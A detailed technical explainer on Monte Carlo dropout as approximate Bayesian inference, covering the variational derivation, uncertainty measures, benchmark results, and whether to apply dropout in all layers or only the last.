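# Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference: all layers or only the last?

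## What is Monte Carlo dropout, and what is it meant to measure?

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is a technique for estimating the uncertainty of a neural network's predictions. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at every training step and stops when training ends. MC dropout continues this at prediction time, so the network processes the same input many times, each time with different units switched off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is used as the measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016) named the technique in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* and argued that the average approximates a Bayesian prediction, which weights every possible setting of the network by its probability given the data.

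The technique does not specify where in the network to apply dropout. Some practitioners apply it in every layer and others only just before the last one, and this choice can affect both accuracy and the uncertainty estimate.

### From an input to class probabilities

A network that classifies images or text is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and usually passes the results through a simple non-linear function. The numbers that come out of the intermediate layers are features, one per unit. The final layer is linear and turns the last set of features into one score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

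softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For instance, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is called the confidence.

### Dropout as a training method

A large network with limited training data tends to overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in the training set and does worse on new examples. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed dropout as a remedy in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. Each time a training example is used, each hidden unit is omitted with probability 0.5, so no unit can rely on particular other units to correct its mistakes. They tested dropout on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The best published result for a plain feedforward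 network, without enlarged training data or similar aids, was 160 test errors. Dropping half the hidden units and capping the size of the weights reduced this to about 130, and also dropping 20% of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write the operation for one layer as

y = f(Wx) ∘ m

where x is the layer's input, W its weights, f the non-linear function, and ∘ multiplication element by element. The vector m is the mask. Each of its entries is 0 with probability p, the dropout rate, and 1 otherwise. (Gal and Ghahramani's formulas use p for the probability of keeping a unit, so a reader has to replace their p with 1 − p.)

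Standard dropout turns the masks off at test time and makes a single deterministic pass. More units are then active than during training, so it multiplies the layer's output by 1 − p to keep the next layer's inputs from being too large. Scaling the surviving units up by 1/(1 − p) during training has the same effect and makes scaling at test time unnecessary.

If dropout can remove any of n units, there are 2ⁿ possible masks and so 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, all sharing one set of weights. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) treat the scaled network as a fast approximation to the average of them all. They also tried the slower method of sampling masks at test time and averaging the predictions. On MNIST, the sampled average needed about 50 masks to match the scaled network's error rate. With more masks it did slightly better, but by well under one standard deviation.

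### Monte Carlo dropout, step by step

That sampled average is already the predictive half of MC dropout. The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the network with dropout, drawing a new mask for every training example.
2. At prediction time, leave dropout on and run the same input through the network T times, with a new mask each time.
3. Average the T softmax vectors to get the prediction.
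4. Measure how far the T vectors differ from one another to get the uncertainty estimate.

Standard dropout trains the network in the same way as MC dropout but predicts with a single scaled pass, so there is no spread to measure. MC dropout needs T passes instead of one to produce that spread, although they can run in parallel.

Step 4 allows several choices. *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways to turn the passes into a confidence score. The first is the highest probability in the averaged vector, which reflects disagreement between passes only to the extent that it lowers that average. The second is the standard deviation, across passes, of the predicted class's probability, with a low deviation counting as high confidence. The third lets each pass vote for its top class and takes the entropy of the votes. Entropy measures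 how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. If 100 passes all vote for the same class, it is 0, and if they split 60 to 40, it is about 0.67.

### Why one softmax output is not enough

Monte Carlo dropout needs extra passes because a single softmax output gives the probability of each class on the assumption that one particular setting of the weights is right. Other settings might fit the training data equally well and classify the new input differently, which a single output doesn't reflect. The softmax makes this problem worse by turning large gaps between logits into probabilities near 0 or 1. With two classes, a gap of 10 gives one class a probability of 0.99995, but if another dropout mask reverses the gap, the same class gets 0.00005. Either result can occur far from the training data, where little constrains the logits.

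Gal and Ghahramani illustrate this with a rotated digit. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the full MNIST training set with a dropout rate of 0.5. They then rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to produce 12 images, and ran each through the network 100 times with dropout on. The predicted class was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. For the upright digit, the 100 logits for class 1 were well separated from those for the other classes. For the images in the middle, the logits for different classes overlapped, and the softmax outputs ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A single pass on one of those images could have returned "5" with a probability close to 1. Gal and Ghahramani advise asking a human for the label in such cases.

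The example is vivid, but it is weak evidence because it covers one digit and one network, and the result is read off a scatter plot. It is also an odd founding demonstration of MC dropout for classification, in view of later debates, because it used last-layer dropout while the paper's theory concerns dropout before every weight layer. The LeNet in this experiment had dropout only before its last fully connected layer, which Gal and Ghahramani describe as the usual way to use it in convolutional networks.

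The softmax value is still useful because it often ranks predictions well, with the wrong ones towards the bottom. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) cites earlier experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which it did this better than MC dropout. Brosse and colleagues sampled the last layer's weights in a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), adding noise to the training updates instead of using dropout. A correctly classified chimpanzee had an average top probability of 0.9999 with almost no spread. A seal that the network mistook for a worm had an average of 0.90 and a visibly larger spread, so either the lower average or the larger spread could have warned of the error.

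### Two places to put the mask

For a network with three weight layers, the two placements look like this:

```
All-layer:   input → MASK → weights 1 → features → MASK → weights 2
                   → features → MASK → final weights → logits → softmax

Last-layer:  input → weights 1 → features → weights 2
                   → features → MASK → final weights → logits → softmax
```

Strict all-layer dropout puts a mask before every weight layer, which is how *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes the method. Last-layer dropout puts a mask only on the features that enter the final linear layer. Everything before that mask is deterministic, so the network can compute the features once and repeat only the last multiplication T times.

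Published experiments follow these definitions loosely. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested both placements as "Dropout" and "LL Dropout". In their residual network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), "Dropout" meant a mask before every convolutional and fully connected layer, except on the raw input. In their LeNet for MNIST, "Dropout" meant a mask before each of the two fully connected layers and none in the convolutional layers, which is much closer to the last-layer variant.

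Methods that count as last-layer dropout also differ in how they train the network. Gal and Ghahramani trained the whole LeNet with its one dropout mask in place, so the earlier layers could adapt to the noise. Brosse and colleagues trained an ordinary network to convergence, stored its final features, and then trained only the last layer further with dropout.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

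The spread should capture epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right and would shrink with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data themselves, such as a blurred sensor reading or a digit so badly written that readers disagree about it, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Kendall and Gal compared the two in a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The aleatoric estimate rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera, while the epistemic estimate rose where the scene was hard to interpret, including a footpath that the network failed to detect.

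For a classifier with random masks, a common formula splits the total into these two parts. Write p₁, …, p_T for the softmax vectors from the T passes, p̄ for their average and H for entropy. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pₜ) + remainder

with the left side as total uncertainty, the average entropy as the aleatoric part and the remainder as the epistemic part. Suppose every pass on a two-class problem returns (0.5, 0.5). The total is 0.69, the average entropy is also 0.69, and the remainder is zero: all the masks agree that the case is a toss-up. Now suppose half the passes return (1, 0) and half return (0, 1). The averaged prediction is the same (0.5, 0.5) and the total is still 0.69, but each pass has zero entropy, so the whole amount is epistemic. For predictions of a number, the analogous split adds the variance between passes to a separate term for noise in the data.

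The formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly than the concepts do. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that with finite data, the remainder only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can be far off. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two parts together, notes that measuring an additional feature of each case can shrink the aleatoric part. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the remainder stays at its maximum no matter how many ordinary training examples are added, although a single observation of a different kind would eliminate it.

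Kendall and Gal hold that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs unlike the training data and that aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot. But *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which, among methods that use this kind of split, the aleatoric scores identified such inputs better than the epistemic scores did. The two terms are still useful for describing what MC dropout is meant to measure, but they are not a reliable guide to what a particular score measures.

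### How researchers score the results

Since nobody can observe the "true" uncertainty of a prediction, researchers score the probabilities against the correct labels. Five measures recur.

| Measure | Definition | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Share of predictions that are correct | 73 correct out of 100 gives 73% |
| Negative log-likelihood, NLL (lower is better) | Average of −log of the probability given to the correct class | A probability of 0.8 on the correct class costs 0.22; a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61 |
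| Brier score (lower is better) | Average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer coded as 1 and 0s | Predicting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the first class is correct gives 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14, or 0.047 after division by the three classes |
| Expected calibration error, ECE (lower is better) | Average gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of predictions with similar confidence | 100 predictions at 0.8 with 70 correct, plus 100 at 0.6 with 60 correct, give (0.10 + 0) / 2 = 0.05 |
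| Area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC (lower is better) | Average error rate as the system refuses more and more of its least confident cases | With one error in four cases, AURC is 0.06 if the error has the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it has the highest |

NLL and the Brier score reach their best expected value only when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. ECE lacks this property. Ovadia and colleagues note that a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions contain no information about the particular input.

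AURC assesses how well confidence scores rank a model's predictions. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the foremost measure for systems that may decline to answer. In an example from Geifman and colleagues, a network on CIFAR-100 had an error rate of about 0.29 over all 10,000 test images and about 0.06 over the half on which it was more confident. AURC also depends on the network's accuracy. Even a perfect ranking would have given that network an AURC of 0.048, so Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum when they compare confidence scores.

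All five measures require a correct label. Out-of-distribution inputs don't have one because they belong to none of the training classes, so researchers instead check whether the model's confidence is lower, or its entropy higher, than on familiar inputs.

### Why accuracy and uncertainty can part ways

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. The other measures depend on the probabilities themselves, which can change a great deal while the order of the classes stays the same. Suppose one two-class model is correct 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.99, while another is correct 85% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.85. The second has the better ECE (0 against 0.09) and NLL (0.42 against 0.47). The first has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.13), because the Brier score penalises a confident mistake less severely than the logarithm in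 NLL does. A claim that one method has "better uncertainty" than another can therefore depend on which score is used.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on the same test data got worse. They argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence, which then exceeds its accuracy on new data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found, however, that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet.

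Ovadia and colleagues found the opposite pattern on MNIST with LeNet. Of the methods they compared, stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test images. It had by far the best Brier score when they strongly rotated or shifted the images.

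## How does dropout at test time approximate a Bayesian prediction?

A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible settings of a network's weights, whereas MC dropout averages over T randomly thinned copies of one trained network. Gal and Ghahramani connect the two by treating each dropout mask as a random draw of the weights. On their account, ordinary dropout training brings the distribution of those draws as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior. They use variational inference, which replaces an intractable distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. The fullest derivation is in *Bayesian Deep Learning*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis (2016).

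### The exact prediction and why it is out of reach

Let ω be all the weight matrices W₁, …, W_L of a network with L weight layers, and let f(x, ω) be the network's output for input x. The training data are N inputs X with their outputs Y. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior p(ω), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before seeing the data. Gal uses an independent normal distribution for each weight, with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A larger l favours smaller weights, and so functions that change more slowly with the input. The length-scale has the same unit as the inputs, so multiplying every input by 100 and setting l to 100 gives the same model as the original inputs with l = 1.

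The analysis also needs a likelihood, which is the probability of an output given the input and the weights. When the output is a number, the usual assumption is that it equals the network's output plus normally distributed noise:

p(y | x, ω) = N(y; f(x, ω), 1/τ)

Here N(y; a, v) is the normal density at y with mean a and variance v. The constant τ is the model precision, the inverse of the noise variance.

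Bayes' rule combines the prior and the likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data:

p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X)

The posterior predictive distribution for a new input x* then weights every setting by its posterior probability:

p(y* | x*, X, Y) = ∫ p(y* | x*, ω) p(ω | X, Y) dω

For linear regression with normal noise and a normal prior, the posterior over the weights and the Bayesian prediction both have closed-form expressions. The non-linear functions between the layers of a neural network rule out such expressions. The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(Y | X), is an integral over every weight, and a large network has millions of them.

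### Turning masks into random weights

Dropout adds noise to features, but a posterior is a distribution over weights. One line of algebra converts the first into the second. Let h be the features that enter a layer with weight matrix M, and let z be the mask on them. Then

M(z ∘ h) = (M diag(z)) h

where diag(z) is a square matrix with z on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Dropping feature j therefore has the same effect as setting column j of the weight matrix to zero. With three features and two outputs:

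```
M = [ 2  -1   3 ]      h = (1, 2, 1)      M h = (3, 9)
    [ 0   4   1 ]

z = (1, 0, 1)          M diag(z) = [ 2  0  3 ]      output = (5, 1)
                                   [ 0  0  1 ]
```

This suggests a family of distributions over weights to stand in for the posterior. For every layer i,

Wᵢ = Mᵢ diag(zᵢ)

with a separate random mask zᵢ for each layer. The resulting distribution is q(ω). The matrices Mᵢ are its adjustable parameters, and they are simply the weights that a dropout network stores and trains.

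The choice of q is the first and most drastic approximation in the derivation. Under q, each column of a weight matrix has only two possible values, the trained one and zero, and the user fixes the probability of each in advance. The true posterior may not look like this. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, call it a fairly weak approximation and accept it because it adds no parameters. The common alternative gives every weight its own normal distribution, with a mean and a variance to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. It also usually treats all weights as independent, whereas under q the weights that multiply the same feature are set to zero together.

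### The variational objective

Variational inference measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions q and r it is

KL(q ‖ r) = ∫ q(ω) log [q(ω) / r(ω)] dω

and it is zero only if the two are identical. The aim is to choose the matrices Mᵢ so that KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω | X, Y)) is as small as possible. That expression contains the unknown posterior, but an identity gets round the difficulty:

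log p(Y | X) = { E_q[log p(Y | X, ω)] − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)) } + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω | X, Y))

where E_q is the average over draws from q. The left side does not depend on the matrices Mᵢ, so any change that raises the expression in braces lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and it involves only the likelihood, the prior and q. Its expected log-likelihood rewards weights that fit the data. Its KL divergence to the prior penalises distributions that stray far from what was plausible at the start.

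The divergence, taken in this direction, penalises q severely for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, and much less for missing regions where the posterior has some, so variational methods tend to understate uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani saw this when they removed stretches from a record of solar irradiance and used a five-layer dropout network to fill them in. The network's uncertainty rose over the gaps but was still too low.

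### One mask per training example

The expected log-likelihood is a sum over the N training examples. Each term is an average over every possible mask, and there are far too many masks to enumerate. Dropout training draws one mask for each example and uses the log-likelihood under that mask in place of the average.

Suppose dropout removes one unit of a network with probability p = 0.1, and the loss on some example is 0.2 with the unit and 1.0 without it. The exact average loss is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. Each random draw gives either 0.2 or 1.0, but the mean over many draws approaches 0.28, so a single draw is an unbiased estimate of the average. Mini-batches, which are small random subsets of the training data, also give an unbiased estimate of the total loss if the batch total is scaled up to the size of the full dataset.

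The randomness in q comes from masks whose probabilities do not depend on M. Each training step can therefore sample a mask, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to M by ordinary backpropagation through the units the mask keeps. Sampling masks adds noise to the objective but does not shift its optimum, so stochastic gradient descent with suitable step sizes still converges to a local optimum of the ELBO.

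For the normal likelihood, −log p(y | x, ω) is (τ/2)‖y − f(x, ω)‖² plus a constant. Dividing the whole objective by τN leaves the best M unchanged and turns this term into the usual squared-error loss, averaged over the training examples.

### How the KL term becomes weight decay

The comparison with the prior takes more work. Under q, a column of weights has two possible values, while the prior is spread over a continuum, and the KL divergence between two such distributions is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace each of the two values with a narrow normal distribution of standard deviation σ. For a column w whose trained value is m,

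q(w) = (1 − p) N(w; m, σ²I) + p N(w; 0, σ²I)

where I is the identity matrix. The divergence from this mixture to the prior has no closed formula either. But if the layer has many units and σ is small, the two components hardly overlap, and then

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) ≈ (1 − p) l² ‖m‖² / 2 + terms that do not depend on m

They then shrink σ to about a computer's rounding precision (their example is 10⁻³³), so a draw from the mixture is numerically either m or zero, which recovers the original masks.

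After division by τN, the complete objective is to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ ½‖yₙ − f(xₙ, ω̂ₙ)‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ‖Mᵢ‖², with λᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) lᵢ² / (2Nτ)

where ω̂ₙ is the network's weights under the mask drawn for example n. The second sum is weight decay, a penalty on squared weights that practitioners have long used against overfitting. Dropout training with weight decay therefore minimises, up to the approximations above, the divergence between q and the posterior. A network that someone has already trained this way needs no change before it can produce uncertainty estimates.

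Any positive weight decay corresponds to some prior, since the formula for λᵢ can be rearranged to give lᵢ² = 2Nτλᵢ/(1 − pᵢ). The match is looser for the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, because they have no mask and so their penalty should lack the factor 1 − p. More importantly, *Bayesian Deep Learning* notes in a footnote that well-calibrated uncertainty requires tuning the dropout rate as well as the weights, for instance by comparing several rates on validation data.

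The terms without m do not affect the training of M, but they change the value of the ELBO. *Deep Insights*, a later chapter of the same thesis, notes that the bound becomes looser as σ shrinks and diverges to minus infinity at σ = 0. This makes the bound unreliable for choosing constants such as l. A prior restricted to a finite set of weight values avoids the problem and makes the KL term match weight decay exactly instead of approximately.

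Linear regression allows a check on what dropout training optimises, because the average over masks has an exact formula there. With m now the vector of regression weights, noise variance 1 and l = 1, *Deep Insights* derives the objective

‖Y − (1 − p)Xm‖² + p(1 − p) Σⱼ sⱼ mⱼ² + (1 − p)‖m‖²

where sⱼ is the sum of squares of input j over the training set. (A further term depends only on p.) The middle part is a penalty that nobody put in by hand. It comes from the likelihood, through the noise of the masks, and it falls most heavily on weights attached to large inputs. If training also chooses p, the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit, and q shrinks to a single point. With p fixed, as in ordinary practice, the masks still vary however much data there is, which is one of the main objections to the Bayesian interpretation.

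### The mean and variance of a prediction

To predict, MC dropout puts q in the place of the posterior and T random draws in the place of the integral. Write f₁, …, f_T for the network's outputs on x* in T passes with fresh masks. The predictive mean is

E[y*] ≈ f̄ = (1/T) Σₜ fₜ

and, for a single output, the predictive variance is

Var[y*] ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ (fₜ − f̄)²

With several outputs, the squared difference becomes an outer product, and the formula gives a covariance matrix. The sample variance of the passes is the epistemic part, and 1/τ is the aleatoric part, which is the same for every input in this version of the model.

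Suppose five passes return 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and the noise variance is 0.22. The mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 0.08. Adding the noise variance gives a predictive variance of 0.30, most of it from noise in the data, and a standard deviation of about 0.55. Reporting only the spread of the passes would give a standard deviation of 0.28, about half the correct figure under the model.

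Standard dropout makes a single pass with the average weights, (1 − p)M, so it approximates only the predictive mean. Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the difference with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units, at dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2, and extrapolated beyond the training period. None of the networks reproduced the seasonal cycle. At a point far from the data, standard dropout predicted a clearly wrong value and gave no estimate of its uncertainty. MC dropout was also wrong there, but its standard deviation increased with distance from the data.

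That growth in uncertainty depended on the non-linear function between layers. It occurred with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. With the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1, the uncertainty stayed bounded however far the extrapolation went. The plots used 1,000 passes, although 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

Some applications need only one pass, because each pass is a draw from q. In Thompson sampling, an agent that learns by trial and error draws one plausible model, acts as if it were true, and draws again for the next action. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on a simulated agent that collected rewards in a two-dimensional world, with a dropout rate of 0.1 before every weight layer. After a short phase of random moves, its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches of training. A network with the same structure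 that explored by taking occasional random actions needed 175 batches. The dropout agent appeared to stop improving after about 1,000 batches, because it kept sampling when it could have exploited what it had learned.

### Where the noise variance comes from

The predictive variance requires a value for τ, and the link between weight decay and the prior supplies one:

τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ)

Here τ is the model precision, p the dropout rate, l the prior length-scale, N the number of training examples and λ the weight-decay coefficient. (With p reversed, as in the 2016 paper, the numerator is pl².)

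Take 1 − p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 10,000 and λ = 0.00001. Then

τ = 0.9 × 1 / (2 × 10,000 × 0.00001) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

so the noise variance 1/τ is 0.22 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.47, in the units of the output. Doubling λ halves τ and so doubles the implied noise variance. Doubling the amount of data while leaving λ alone has the same effect, even though extra data do not make measurements noisier. Someone who collects more data and believes the noise unchanged should therefore reduce λ in proportion.

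The formula assumes a loss of half the squared error. Many software packages use the full squared error, which removes the 2 from the denominator. The same settings then give τ = 9 and a noise variance of 0.11, so overlooking this difference changes the variance by a factor of two.

An analyst can choose the weight decay λ by validation error, fix l from a belief about how quickly the function varies, and compute τ from the identity. Alternatively, the analyst can tune τ directly and use the identity to compute λ.

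### The 2016 regression benchmark

Gal and Ghahramani took the second route when they tested the predictive distribution on ten public regression datasets, ranging from 308 to 515,345 examples. They copied the set-up of Hernández-Lobato and Adams, whose 2015 method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), passes distributions through the network instead of single numbers. They compared dropout with PBP and with an earlier variational method (VI) that Graves published in 2011. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 units, and the dropout rates were 0.05 and 0.005. They chose τ with an automatic search based on validation log-likelihood, and used l = 0.01 for most datasets.

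The two measures were root-mean-square error (RMSE), which concerns only the predictive mean, and the predictive log-likelihood, which also depends on the variance:

log p(y* | x*) ≈ log [ (1/T) Σₜ N(y*; fₜ, 1/τ) ]

For the five passes in the example above, a true value of 2.2 gives a log-likelihood of −0.34, and a true value of 4 gives −5.9. A model with a larger noise variance would have a slightly lower log-likelihood in the first case and a much higher one in the second.

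Three of the ten datasets show the range of results, as averages over 20 random splits of the data with standard errors:

| Dataset (examples) | Measure | VI | PBP | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing (506) | RMSE | 4.32 ± 0.29 | 3.01 ± 0.18 | 2.97 ± 0.19 |
| | Log-likelihood | −2.90 ± 0.07 | −2.57 ± 0.09 | −2.46 ± 0.06 |
| Concrete strength (1,030) | RMSE | 7.19 ± 0.12 | 5.67 ± 0.09 | 5.23 ± 0.12 |
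| | Log-likelihood | −3.39 ± 0.02 | −3.16 ± 0.02 | −3.04 ± 0.02 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics (308) | RMSE | 6.89 ± 0.67 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.11 ± 0.09 |
| | Log-likelihood | −3.43 ± 0.16 | −1.63 ± 0.02 | −1.55 ± 0.03 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets. The RMSE results don't support the paper's claim of a significant improvement on every dataset except yacht hydrodynamics. On Boston, MC dropout's RMSE is 0.04 lower than PBP's, with standard errors near 0.2, and on two other datasets all three methods have the same RMSE to two decimal places.

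It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from dropout. On Boston housing, a network without dropout (p = 0) reached an RMSE of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, already far ahead of VI and about level with PBP, so dropout added a fairly small improvement. Training time had at least as large an effect. The dropout networks trained for ten times as many passes over the data as PBP, to give similar running times. When Gal and Ghahramani multiplied the number of passes by ten again, the RMSE fell from 1.11 to 0.72 on yacht and from 2.97 to 2.80 on Boston.

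The dropout rates were much lower than is usual in image classification. At p = 0.005, about 78% of passes drop none of the 50 hidden units. A network with one hidden layer also has only two weight layers, so the benchmark provides little evidence about where masks belong in a deep network.

### Classification

For a classifier, the likelihood is the softmax probability of the correct class. The loss is the negative log of that probability and τ is set to 1. The rest of the derivation carries over, and the prediction is the average of the softmax vectors:

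p(y* = c | x*) ≈ (1/T) Σₜ softmax(fₜ)_c

No separate noise variance is needed, because each softmax vector already gives the uncertainty in the label under one setting of the weights. With τ fixed, the identity links λ only to the length-scale l. The settings of the earlier example (1 − p = 0.9, N = 10,000, λ = 0.00001) imply l = 0.47, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 2.1 for each weight.

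A variance is awkward to define for class labels, so *Bayesian Deep Learning* uses three other measures of spread. Predictive entropy and mutual information are the total and the epistemic remainder in the entropy formula given earlier. Mutual information measures how much learning the true weights would reveal about the label. For the variation ratio, the analyst draws one label at random from each pass's softmax vector and computes

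variation ratio = 1 − (count of the most common label) / T

The measures diverge once passes are unsure of their own answers. The table gives their values for a network that distinguishes dogs from cats, with many passes and natural logarithms:

| Softmax vectors across passes | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
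| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.6, 0.4) | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

In the last row, every pass gives "dog" the highest probability, though that probability varies from pass to pass. Nearly all the entropy comes from within the passes, so the mutual information is small.

As T grows, the variation ratio approaches one minus the highest averaged probability, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the simplest confidence score and does not isolate disagreement between masks. Counting the top class from each pass gives a different result. If every pass returns (0.6, 0.4), the top class is always the same, but the variation ratio is about 0.4. Of the three measures in the table, only mutual information is zero whenever the passes agree. This makes it useful in active learning, where a system chooses which examples a human should label next and gains little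 from inherently ambiguous ones.

### Two models behind the same procedure

The derivation so far treats the network as a Bayesian neural network, with a prior directly on its weights. The 2016 paper instead presents dropout as approximating a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A covariance function k(x, x′) determines how strongly the values at x and x′ vary together.

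Gal and Ghahramani begin with the covariance function

k(x, x′) = ∫ p(w) p(b) g(wᵀx + b) g(wᵀx′ + b) dw db

where g is the network's non-linear function. They replace the integral with an average over K random draws of w and b. Each draw then behaves like one hidden unit, and a function from the approximate process is a weighted sum of K such units with normally distributed weights. That is a network with one hidden layer and random weights. Feeding the output of one process into the next gives a deeper network. From there the same q and the same variational steps lead to dropout training.

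This reading adds an approximation, since a finite number of units stands in for the full covariance function. But it explains the carbon dioxide result, because ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent correspond to different covariance functions, which imply different behaviour far from the data. It also gives a reason not to expect calibrated uncertainty. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends on a covariance function that the analyst chooses in advance, and MC dropout inherits this dependence. Gal and Ghahramani suggest judging an uncertainty by its rank among the validation cases and not by its absolute size. For example, a standard deviation of 5 is high if nearly all validation cases have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but low if most have standard deviations between 10 and 15.

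The Bayesian neural network interpretation does not rely on a Gaussian process, so it covers operations that may have no Gaussian process counterpart. In their paper on convolutional networks, Gal and Ghahramani apply it to convolution, in which a small set of weights, the kernel, slides across an image. They rewrite convolution as a matrix product over image patches so that the derivation applies. They draw a new mask for each patch, so a single pass can use a kernel in one part of the image and drop it in another. *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference*, also by Gal and Ghahramani, extends the argument to deep learning models in general.

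Treating the weights as random can change how dropout is applied in practice. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time, using the same weight matrices at every step. If those weights are random, they must be drawn once for the whole sentence, so the same dropout mask must apply at every step. If the mask applies to the words themselves, it drops either both instances of "the" in "the dog and the cat" or neither. Viewing dropout as an average over thinned networks does not by itself require the same mask at every step.

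### What a missing mask means

The placement of dropout determines which layers get a Bayesian treatment. If a layer's dropout rate is zero, every entry of its mask is 1, so Wᵢ = Mᵢ on every pass and the layer's weights have only one possible setting under q. Weight decay still applies to the layer, so training finds a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate of its weights, which is the single most probable value given the data and the prior. Gal and Ghahramani therefore describe a network with masks in only some layers as a mixture of MAP estimates and Bayesian ones.

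Last-layer dropout is the extreme case. The distribution q fixes W₁ to W_{L−1} at their trained values and varies only W_L, so the predictive integral reduces to

p(y* | x*, X, Y) ≈ ∫ p(y* | h(x*), W_L) q(W_L) dW_L

where h(x*) is the deterministic feature vector for the new input. *Bayesian Deep Learning* describes the layers below the mask as a fixed transformation of the data, with a Bayesian network on top. When only the final linear layer has a mask, that network is a Bayesian version of ordinary logistic regression, applied to features that the model takes as given.

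A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 units and 10 outputs has 647,000 weights, not counting biases. All-layer dropout makes all of them random, while last-layer dropout makes only 5,000 random, or 0.8%. If two settings of the earlier layers fit the training data equally well but extract different features from an unfamiliar image, the spread of predictions under last-layer dropout cannot reflect that ambiguity, because every pass uses the same features.

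The position of the first mask matters for the same reason. A mask makes the weights that follow it random, so the first weight layer is random only if the raw input is masked. Ovadia and colleagues did not mask the input of the residual network they tested under the name "Dropout", so its first convolution was a point estimate.

Gal and Ghahramani therefore recommend putting a mask before every weight layer, so that no layer can overfit as a point estimate. They acknowledge that practitioners had avoided this because standard dropout after convolutions gave poor results, but say that averaging over masks does much better in some networks, including LeNet in their tests.

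The recommendation does not follow from the variational argument alone. If training could choose a separate dropout rate for each layer, the all-layer family would include last-layer dropout, so the best all-layer distribution would be at least as close to the posterior as the best last-layer one. But users normally fix the rates. A family with p = 0.5 in every layer does not include the distribution with p = 0.5 in the last layer and zero elsewhere, so either could be the better approximation. All-layer dropout makes more of the weights random, but the distribution it imposes on each weight may be much wider than the posterior.

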